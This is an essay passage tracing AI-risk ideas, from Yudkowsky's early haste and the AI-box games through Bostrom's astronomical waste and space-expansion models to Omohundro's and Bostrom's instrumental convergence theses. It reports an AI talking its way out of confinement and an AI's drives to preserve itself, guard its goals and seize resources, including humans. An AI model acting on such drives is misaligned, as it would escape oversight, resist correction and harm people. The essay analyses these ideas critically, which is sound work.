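That limit depends heavily on n. If nanotechnology has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and AI has a 50 percent chance, waiting gives a 5 percent chance of survival, and hurrying is better unless it raises the AI risk above 95 percent. This explains how Yudkowsky could say that the odds of a hostile AI hardly mattered. But if n is 1 percent and a is 20 percent, the limit is 20.8 percent, so hurrying is a mistake if the extra carelessness adds more than 0.8 percentage points to the AI risk. Yudkowsky's case for speed relied on a very high value of n, which was a guess about weapons that nobody knew how to build.

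The example also assumes that hurrying works. If hurrying produces AI before nanotechnology only one time in ten, then the other nine times people have to survive nanotechnology and then a rushed AI. With the original risks of 30 percent for nanotechnology and 20 percent for unhurried AI, hurrying now improves the odds of survival only if the risk from rushed AI is below about 23 percent, down from 44. The dates Yudkowsky considered realistic in 1999 put nanotechnology before AI, so his situation was closer to this one.

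Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* compares the same two effects using a survey from a 2008 conference at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, getting safe AI a year sooner removes about 0.16 points of risk, but it also leaves one less year to prepare. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, losing one of them adds 0.125 points of risk, so speeding up slightly reduces the total. If ten years would be enough, losing one adds 0.25 points, and speeding up increases the total.

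Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was deciding which research to fund, concluded that the net effect "seems unclear". It listed many limitations of the model, one of which also applies to Bostrom's argument. If AI would arrive in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060 anyway, getting AI sooner doesn't reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because AI was already going to come first.

### From building AI to warning about it

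Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI years before his deadlines for nanotechnology passed. According to Timelines, he realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Others on the extropians' list had seen part of the problem. In a thread called *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, one member warned that bad programming at the very beginning could make an AI "utterly unpredictable and potentially very dangerous".

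In 2001 the institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long work on how to design an AI's goals so that it would be benevolent. Programmers would now have to build in benevolence deliberately instead of leaving it to chance. The institute did not yet see this as a reason to give up its plan to build the AI.

In the long run, though, the new view undermined the case for speed. Hurrying to build an AI with even odds of disaster may be worthwhile if the alternative is almost certain death. But if nearly every AI is deadly unless its makers first solve a hard problem about goals, building one before they solve it carries a risk close to 100 percent. Hurrying then makes sense only if waiting is also practically hopeless.

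In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) called his early plans a mistake that could have killed everyone if he had been able to carry them out. By then he had also tried to show that confining an AI would fail. In March 2002 he played a confined AI in a conversation with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper and ended up letting it out. David McFadzean and Carl Shulman also let it out as gatekeepers, in July 2002 and 2005 respectively. The conversations illustrated Vinge's point that a prisoner can escape by talking, though three conversations between people prove little about machines.

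The institute's official purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's opinions. Until 2006 it was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added the aim of supporting other researchers, and in 2010 it turned to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. From 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and the institute would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". That year it also decided to do less public outreach and more mathematics, so the public warnings it is now known for came later.

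Those warnings went much further than anything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had once been ready to move to Australia to escape AI regulation, but the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes his later call for a moratorium that governments would enforce by military action if necessary, including an airstrike on "a rogue datacenter". In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a profile in DT Next, he said all he wanted from life was for the world to "turn back from super-intelligent AI".

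In both positions, he argues that one technology, first nanotechnology and later AI, will probably kill everyone, and that almost any measure that prevents this is justified. His first forecast failed. That does not show that the second is wrong, but it is a reason to ask for more than his confidence before accepting extreme measures.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2011 Dario Amodei joined a phone call about the institute between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors. This does not show that the institute influenced him. Ten years later he co-founded Anthropic, an AI company whose argument for its existence seems similar to Yudkowsky's. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company called its work "a calculated bet" because it thought that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better for developers focused on safety to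 be at the forefront.

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

In November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was the purpose of Yudkowsky's seed AI. Amodei also denied that his strategy had ever meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He said Anthropic aimed to set an example of responsible practice that competitors would have to match.

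In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone down, which is a good reason to have someone else write them, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

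Amodei still expects AI to remove other dangers. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Neither hope is a reason to hurry in the way that fear of nanotechnology once was. Disease kills many people every year, so delay does real harm, but disease is not about to kill everyone.

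Carelessly built AI might be a comparable danger, but hurrying does not gain time against it as it would have against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could treat nanotechnology as a separate danger with its own timetable, so building AI a year sooner would gain a year. When the danger is other people's AI, a company that moves faster also makes its rivals move faster. Amodei acknowledges this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

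He nevertheless rejects a pause, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Drexler gave much the same reason in 1986 for not suppressing research on assemblers.

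## How did Dyson spheres and star-sized computers raise the stakes of AI risk?

How long people should wait for safer AI depends partly on what they lose by waiting. For Amodei, that includes the earlier cures for diseases that AI might have found. In 2003 Nick Bostrom considered a far larger loss, the people who could be living around other stars if technology advanced faster. He concluded that even a loss that large was no reason to put speed before safety. He took a key number from a member of the extropians' email list who had imagined computers surrounding a star, an idea that went back to a 1960 suggestion for finding aliens.

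### Starlight and waste heat

Astronomers had just begun to listen for radio messages from other civilizations, which works only if those civilizations send them. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson proposed looking for heat instead. Whatever a civilization does with its star's energy, the energy ends up as heat that it has to get rid of. A structure built around a star would glow in the infrared if the structure's temperature were 200 to 300 kelvin, roughly the range on Earth.

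Dyson assumed that population and industry grow until they run out of matter or energy. For the solar system, he set those limits at the mass of Jupiter and the output of the Sun. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in just under 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the planet's mass would make a layer two or three metres thick, which Dyson thought people could live in comfortably. He therefore expected an industrial species to surround its star within a few thousand years.

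Dyson added that he was not predicting this for humanity. According to Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020), he had in mind a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. He soon had to explain that he did not mean a solid shell, which he called "mechanically impossible". Wright also reports that Dyson credited the original idea to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. In 2008, Dyson called the whole thing "a little joke", as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

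Other people took the idea more seriously because of the amount of energy involved. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, almost all of which misses the planets and goes off into space. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion. In 2015 humanity used power equal to about a ten-thousandth of that.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilizations by how much energy they use. He wanted to know which ones could broadcast across the Galaxy. A Type I civilization uses about as much energy as humanity did then, 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses energy on the scale of its galaxy. His definition, reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), gives a finished Dyson sphere as an example of Type II. Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800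 if its energy use grew 1 percent a year. The second figure cannot be right, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and exponential growth has to slow down once it depends on reaching new stars.

Searches for Dyson spheres have so far found nothing convincing. One survey of infrared sources across the sky produced four good candidates, all of which were probably distant red giants. Another covered about 100,000 galaxies and found no sign of a civilization turning more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight into heat.

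### Planets as computers

The extropians wanted to use a star's energy for computing, rather than for living space as Dyson's aliens did. They used the word *computronium* for matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Writers usually credit the word to Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of MIT, who in 1991 described "programmable matter", a block of tiny identical processors that exchange data only with their neighbours, much like the squares in von Neumann's grid. Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, recalls that people first discussed computronium on the extropians' list. The list may have been the first place where people discussed planet-sized quantities of it.

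Keith Henson, who co-founded the L5 Society, seems to have started the talk of planet-sized computers. In August 1999 Anders Sandberg told the list that the "Jupiter brain" probably went back to Henson's idea of converting Jupiter into computers that would run versions of Henson. Henson belonged to both movements, and for him it was a short step from O'Neill's plan to turn asteroids into homes to using the same raw material for minds.

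Some early estimates ignored the power supply. In May 1999 a member of the list calculated that a Jupiter-sized ball, one-tenth filled with Drexler's nanocomputers, could run about 10⁴⁹ instructions a second. But erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each instruction erased a single bit, the Jupiter brain would need the output of about 75 Suns.

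Yudkowsky followed these discussions too. In *TECH* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted that June, he celebrated a news report that he thought removed one of the physical limits on Jupiter brains. He proposed folding many of them into pockets of space that were bigger on the inside, though he admitted he did not know whether physics would permit it.

### Heat and delay

Sandberg did the physics more carefully. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later blog post, he considers a ball of radius R in which every cubic metre gives off P watts. The ball produces (4/3)πR³P watts of heat. Its surface can radiate 4πR²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

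R = 3σT⁴/P.

Molecular materials melt at around 3,600 kelvin, so a ball that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of at most about two kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a generous figure for computer chips, the limit is 29 centimetres.

Sandberg considers reversible computing, which avoids most of the heat by erasing as few bits as possible. Running the machine at about 3 percent of its original speed cuts the heat from each part by a factor of 1,000. A ball-shaped computer can then be 1,000 times as wide and hold a billion times as much machinery. In total it does about 30 million times as much computing, which favours very large, slow computers.

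Signal delay limits computers this large. Light needs 0.04 seconds to cross a planet with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so the whole planet could act in step only about 25 times a second. Wiring also takes up room. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) presents a design for a 9,000-kilometre sphere called Zeus, in which communication links fill more than 99.9 percent of the volume and the processors and memory sit in a surface layer 1.35 kilometres thick. Hanson (1999) announced the paper that December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*.

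By then Robert Bradbury had proposed a swarm of computers in nested shells around a star, which he named a "Matrioshka brain" after the Russian nesting dolls. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called the Jupiter brain obsolete because anything that compact would melt if it used all of a star's power, and pumping coolant through it would waste most of the energy. In his design, the innermost shell would run on starlight, and each shell beyond it would run cooler and slower on waste heat from the one inside. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a post to the list that December, each shell would orbit as close to the star as its materials could withstand, to keep delays short.

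*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds that nesting shells brings little or no advantage for computation. The number of bits a machine can erase depends on how much entropy it produces in turning hot starlight into cooler waste heat, and several shells produce no more entropy than one shell at the temperature of the outermost. A colder shell can do more computing with the same starlight, but halving the temperature takes 16 times the area and only about doubles the computing. The best use of limited material is therefore usually a small, hot sphere. In an earlier review, Wright estimates that a typical Dyson sphere could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations a second.

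Henson, who had co-founded a society for living in space, eventually gave up on star-sized computers because signals would take too long to cross them. He expects people who have uploaded their minds to compete to think faster. He calculated that to somebody thinking a million times faster than a human, a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would seem to take 2,169 years. The correct figure is about 63 years, since light makes the round trip in about 33 minutes, but that is still too long for a conversation. Henson worked out that a community able to talk normally at that speed would have to fit within 300 metres, and that the best place to cool it would be the deep ocean.

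Communication delay limits the size of a single mind or a close community, but not how many of them a star can power. Tim Freeman made this point in a comment on Henson's article, writing that small communities could keep founding new ones until they filled the universe, though it would be full of "squabbling fiefdoms". Bostrom's argument depends only on there being a large number of minds, so the objections to Jupiter brains do little to weaken it.

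### From starlight to lives

Dyson treated captured starlight as a possible sign of aliens. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treated uncaptured starlight as a loss. As he wrote the paper, he pointed out, "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". He estimated the loss from three numbers:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars.
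- Each star could power about 10⁴² operations a second.
- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, and simulating a mind's surroundings would not add much.

Each star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸ at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay would prevent 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom gives the loss as about 10²⁹ lives a second, and once as "more than" that. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the correct figure is nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

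His second number came directly from the extropians. He cites Bradbury's manuscript "Matrioshka Brains" for the computing power of a star and Drexler's *Nanosystems* for the technology, and he thanks Hanson and others for comments. His footnotes show how ideas about nanotechnology and giant computers passed into the ethics of existential risk.

Both computing figures are conservative if the technology works. Wright's figure for a Dyson sphere is 100,000 times Bradbury's 10⁴². The figure for the brain may be too high, which would make the estimated number of minds too low. In *Brain limits*, Merkle estimated that the retina performs about 10¹⁰ simple operations a second and that the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain. At those rates, the supercluster could support at least 1,000 times as many minds.

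The number of people a star could support also depends on whether one counts storage or computing speed. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimated that the solar system has 10⁵⁶ atoms and could store one bit for every few atoms. He put a person and their immediate surroundings at 10¹⁸ bits. At those figures, about 10³⁷ people could be stored around one star. But if they shared Bostrom's 10⁴² operations a second, each would experience one second of life about every 30,000 years.

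Some readers may doubt that a computer can have experiences, and if it can't, 10³⁸ simulated lives are worth nothing. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate for biological people, assuming ten billion around an average star. For comparison, O'Neill put the upper limit on the human population at 20,000 times its 1974 size.

| People living at once | Around one star | In the Virgo Supercluster |
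|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, biological people | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ |
| O'Neill, people in orbital colonies | 8 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁶, if every star matched the Sun |
| Bostrom, minds on computers | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ |

O'Neill's population figure for the Sun is 8,000 times Bostrom's biological one, so Bostrom's estimate of how many biological humans could live in space was conservative. Replacing O'Neill's colonists with computer minds multiplies the population by another 100 billion. Space settlement alone already implied an enormous future, and much of the further increase comes from assuming that minds can run on computers.

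### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom considers whether these numbers mean that we should settle space as quickly as possible, and explains why they don't. The argument for haste is that if each second of delay prevents 10²⁸ lives, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than every charity in history.

Stars last for billions of years. If the resources remain usable for a period T, a delay of length d loses only about d/T of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by an amount p is therefore worth a delay as long as

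p > d/T.

If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gives. A century's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in ten million. Nobody can delay technology by millions of years, so in practice reducing risk always takes priority over speed. Bostrom therefore reduces the utilitarian's duty to "Minimize existential risk!"

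Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument has to defend a fast AI schedule by showing that it makes survival more likely, and cannot appeal to the benefits of getting AI sooner. The argument doesn't settle whether to hurry AI in order to escape the dangers of nanotechnology, because the inequality only compares risk with lost time, and in that case waiting is itself a risk.

The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* says later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly, and suggests calling this "astronomical stakes" instead. The 2003 paper hardly discusses AI, and its argument would apply equally to an asteroid. It became an argument about AI because Bostrom and others came to regard superintelligence as one of the most likely ways to lose everything, and because an AI with bad goals might use the same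 stars for something worthless.

### Mercury and the other galaxies

Bostrom's supercluster is a small part of the *cosmic endowment*, the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how hard it would be to colonize the rest.

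In their plan, robots take Mercury apart and use the material to make solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and power more mining. Each stage supplies energy for a larger one, so the planet is gone in about 31 years. The process is like the NASA team's lunar factory on a far larger scale. Energy is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in 80 minutes.

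In "Eternity in Six Hours," Armstrong and Sandberg describe using a Dyson sphere's collectors to power launchers that send self-copying probes to other galaxies. The title refers to how long the Sun would have to supply the energy. With no losses, six hours of the Sun's output could accelerate about 15 billion tonnes to 99 percent of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes at that speed could reach about four billion galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the others out of range. That leaves more than three tonnes for each galaxy, including whatever the probe needs to slow down when it arrives.

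The energy budget works, but the machinery is unproven. Nobody has built even the lunar factory, and these probes would have to survive collisions with dust at nearly the speed of light and still function after a journey of up to billions of years. The whole argument for astronomical stakes depends on the untested assumption that people can settle other stars.

Armstrong and Sandberg wrote the paper mainly to show that the Fermi paradox is harder to explain than it had seemed. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, civilizations in millions of other galaxies have had time to reach Earth, yet none seems to have done so. One explanation is that civilizations are extremely rare, which would leave the endowment unclaimed. Another is that something usually stops them from spreading, and it might stop humanity too. Bostrom acknowledges a third possibility in a footnote, which is that others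 may settle parts of the region first. The larger the region, the harder this is to rule out.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the endowment could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives run on computers. This figure counts lives over the whole future, so it is not directly comparable with the 10³⁸ alive at one time.

### Do people who may never exist count?

Many people think that morality concerns only those who exist or will exist, so failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. On this "person-affecting" view, which Bostrom considers in his paper, the 10³⁸ unlived lives are not a loss to anyone. Sudden extinction would still be bad because it would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He thought this harm was in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and so very important but not enough to outweigh everything else.

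He also saw that the view might favour developing technology faster. Suppose people now alive have at least a 1 percent chance of surviving long enough, through life extension or a technological singularity, to enjoy the resources of space. They could gain enormously, but only if the technology arrived before they died. Someone who cares only about them has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting.

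About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent. If a safe superintelligence would end death, and only people alive today count, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months. Bostrom's other calculation justified a delay of 10 million years for the same reduction. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact about AI and still disagree about a ten-year pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom examined the person-affecting side of the question and found that accepting a considerable risk of catastrophe can often be better for existing people than waiting.

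The person-affecting view has its own well-known problem. Bostrom notes that almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different policies lead to different future people. On the person-affecting view, a policy that left the world miserable in 2200 would have harmed none of the people living then, because they would not have existed without it. Most people reject that conclusion, which suggests that future lives matter somehow. But it doesn't follow that creating an extra happy life is as good as saving one, and the largest estimates of the stakes depend on something close to that.

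### Tiny chances and lasting risks

Someone who accepts that possible lives count may still distrust multiplying huge numbers of them by tiny probabilities. If a stranger offers to lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ for a dollar, and 10³⁸ lives are at stake, the dollar would save 100 million lives on average. Yudkowsky named this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. No one can tell a chance of one in 10³⁰ from zero, so people who always act on the multiplication can be manipulated by anyone who invents a large enough payoff.

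Defenders reply that the risk from AI is far higher than one in 10³⁰. The median estimate in the 2008 Oxford survey was 5 percent, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. This reply works well for governments and large AI companies, whose decisions might change the risk noticeably, but less well for an individual donor or researcher, whose effect may be minute. Ignoring all small chances isn't satisfactory either, because many risks that each look negligible can add up to a big one.

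The philosopher David Thorstad objects without disputing either the multiplication or the value of future people. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argues that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it less valuable, because a civilization that survives this century must also survive the next one.

In the simplest version, each century is worth v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out before enjoying each one. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing all of the risk in the present century raises it to v/r, a gain of v whatever the size of r. With a risk of 20 percent per century, for example, the expected value rises from four centuries' worth to five.

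Expansion into space makes later centuries more valuable, but not by enough to justify the astronomical figures on its own. Even at the speed of light, the volume a civilization can reach grows only as the cube of time, while its chance of surviving shrinks exponentially. With a 1 percent risk per century, it lasts 10,000 years on average, a tenth of the time light takes to cross the Milky Way. If each century of delay carries that 1 percent chance of extinction, Bostrom's trade-off also changes, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies about a century of delay instead of 10 million years.

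The usual answer is that the risk is unusually high now and will later fall. For a civilization to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century. Settling space could help, since an asteroid or a plague in one solar system would spare the others. But settlements protect people only against disasters that stay local, and a hostile superintelligence could follow them. People who expect the risk to fall almost to zero often rely on a safe superintelligence to keep it there. So the size of the stakes depends partly on whether AI can make civilization permanently secure, which the possibility of star-sized computers does not establish.

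There may also be more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely. *Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill of the research organization Forethought, separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and a surviving civilization achieves 10 percent of what it could, the expected value is 8 percent of that of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. The example compares the possible gains but doesn't establish whether anyone knows how to achieve them.

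It also changes which decisions about space seem urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could bring large-scale space industry much sooner than people expect, perhaps before governments have agreed on who may own what. A group that captured a billionth of the Sun's output would have twice the energy of all the sunlight falling on Earth. If early claims were permanent, a few decisions in this century could determine how people use most of the endowment, even if nobody died.

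### Extinction without the stars

Human extinction would be a disaster even if we ignore the large numbers. It would kill about eight billion people, so a 1 percent chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a year. A government that cared only about its living citizens would still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing that risk.

Counting the people who could someday live around other stars matters when reducing existential risk conflicts with other goals. Someone who counts only people alive today will accept some danger to get medical advances sooner, and will want to compare money spent on AI safety with money spent on malaria. Someone who fully accepts Bostrom's argument will hardly ever accept more existential risk for faster medical advances, or choose to fund malaria work over AI safety.

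## How did expansion into space become an argument about what an AI would want?

Bostrom's population figures and Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan show how much of space's resources a civilization could use, but not whether it would choose to. Physicists first debated that question about aliens. Between about 1980 and 2012, the question shifted from what a civilization would do to what almost any capable machine would do, and the reasons given for expecting expansion changed too.

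### Tipler's probes

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that Earth has had no alien visitors because nobody else in the Galaxy is able to come. Other civilizations would have had plenty of time to get here, and even if most preferred to stay home, just one that chose to travel could have reached Earth.

Five years later the physicist Frank Tipler described a much cheaper way for the exception to happen: aliens send a probe that can build almost anything, including copies of itself, from whatever material it finds. The idea of self-copying spacecraft was already about fifty years old. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, J. D. Bernal proposed them first, and Michael Arbib suggested them in 1974 as a way to contact other species. Tipler added that once a probe arrives, "the entire resources of that solar system become available"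 to whoever controls it. He also expected the probe to be an AI with "intelligence comparable to the human level", as quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion. Reaching more stars would add little to the cost, because the probes build their own successors. After 37 doublings, one probe becomes 137 billion, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy on the lower estimates. Travel takes much longer than copying, since a probe moving at 30 kilometres a second needs about 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. Even so, Tipler thought probes could fill the Galaxy in 300 million years, a small fraction of its age, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026).

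Many of Tipler's critics accepted that the engineering was possible but doubted that a civilization would want to do it. Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters from March 1982, includes one from Frank Drake, a pioneer of the radio search for aliens. Drake disputed the cost, but he thought the basic weakness was Tipler's readiness "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He argued that a rich civilization would first do more appealing things, such as building cities on its oceans and turning its polar regions into gardens. Michael Gerver of MIT pointed out how hard it is to get people to spend $30 billion on something that pays off in 20 years. He could easily believe that fewer than one species in ten billion would spend that much on something that takes 10,000 years.

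The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford worried about losing control of self-replicating probes. Copying errors would build up, the probes' motives might change, and they could compete with their makers for raw materials. He expected a wise society to keep the probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, if it built them at all.

Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gave two reasons why a species would launch its one probe. The first was that a probe is useful for many purposes. He wrote that "almost any motivation we can imagine" would lead a species to launch it, including wanting to talk to other species or to study other stars. The second was about what evolution makes creatures want. Tipler made what he called a reasonable Darwinian assumption, that every intelligent species cares above all about surviving. Such a species must eventually leave its planet, because its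 star will destroy it. Later writers developed the two arguments separately.

### The fastest colonists win

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson took up the evolutionary answer. He complained that astronomers were relying on intuitive theories of how societies behave. He proposed that nobody needs to know what colonists want, because eventually the ones at the frontier will be those who move fastest.

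In his model, "seeds" land at stars, which he calls oases. They grow colonies, and the colonies launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against settlers travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. The expected number of surviving offspring per colony is

G = R/(CA),

where R is what the colony has available to spend on seeds, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. A colony can raise G by waiting longer and growing richer, but it then falls behind.

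At the front, G, the number of surviving offspring per colony, settles at 1. If colonies there regularly had more than one, some could leave a little earlier, accept fewer surviving offspring, and pull ahead to become the new front. A frontier colony might therefore turn its whole oasis into a million seeds of which one survives. Hanson also found that tougher seeds have an enormous advantage. If the risk of destruction is constant per unit of distance, doubling a seed's toughness reduces the number needed to its square root, so a trillion plain seeds are equivalent to a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

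These colonists don't have to enjoy the life. Those who would rather stay and use their oasis for something pleasant fall behind the front.

Hanson announced the paper on the extropians' list in March 1998 and thanked Tipler, Bostrom, Sandberg and Merkle for comments. He credited the paper's central idea, that selection might determine behaviour at the frontier, to a remark by Carl Feynman, who had belonged to the L5 Society's high-school chapter in Pasadena.

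Hanson acknowledges that his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones. His argument requires that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies be free to act on them, and that the process run for a long time. Selection can give the opposite result if something different determines which civilizations survive. He quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonize are the least likely to build empires. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes a similar argument. Both sides can appeal to natural selection because nobody knows what kills civilizations.

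Selection also needs many generations. In the plan by Armstrong and Sandberg, probes fly straight from the solar system to other galaxies, so there are very few generations for selection to act on. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with Hanson's short hops and concludes that competition might then favour different strategies. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman asks how large an advantage pure expanders, the "Locusts", would have over "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the stars with happy lives. The advantage may be small, because Eudaimonians can launch their probes first and build the happy lives afterwards, from material that the Locusts at the front have no time to use.

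The selection argument fails if a single authority controls expansion into space. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A world government, or a single AI that controlled everything, could forbid the race to colonize. Predicting what that AI would do requires asking about its goals.

### The same conclusion from goals

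Some AI researchers had already noticed that a machine could use enormous resources to pursue a harmless goal. Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to help it do so. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the machine turns the whole solar system into computronium, or matter used for computing, and kills everyone in the process.

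The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned such stories into a general argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. He argued that a system that pursues goals will do better if it understands and improves itself. To keep to its goals as it changes, it will work out exactly what they are and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It will protect that function from change, because a future self with different goals would not pursue its current ones. It will protect itself from harm, because it can do little if it is destroyed. It will also acquire resources and use them efficiently, because any computation or physical action takes space, time, matter and energy.

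Omohundro's standard example was a robot that only wants to play good chess. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a restatement on his own site, the robot wants money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power to think about its moves. Its harmless goal therefore gives it a reason for "breaking into computers and robbing banks". Such a system would also prefer to get resources before others do. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expected it to want to explore space and to reach each region first. This resembles Hanson's frontier race, but Hanson's colonists race because slower ones are selected out, while Omohundro's system races because it works out that speed is an advantage.

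In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could be a threat to people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its best-known form, which combines two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The useful technologies he names include molecular nanotechnology and von Neumann probes,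 the latter being Tipler's term.

Bostrom argued that an AI could have reason to keep acquiring resources even after it had enough computers to run its own mind, whereas a person with enough money for a comfortable life might see no point in more. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, and acquiring more of them would keep getting easier. Once an AI had built one working self-copying probe, it could gradually colonize much of the observable universe, provided no one else lived there. He predicted a "sphere of expanding infrastructure" around the home planet, growing at some fraction of the speed of light.

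Nick Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to expand. It could use distant matter to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how to run it better. He added in a footnote that humans might be a threat to such a machine, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources".

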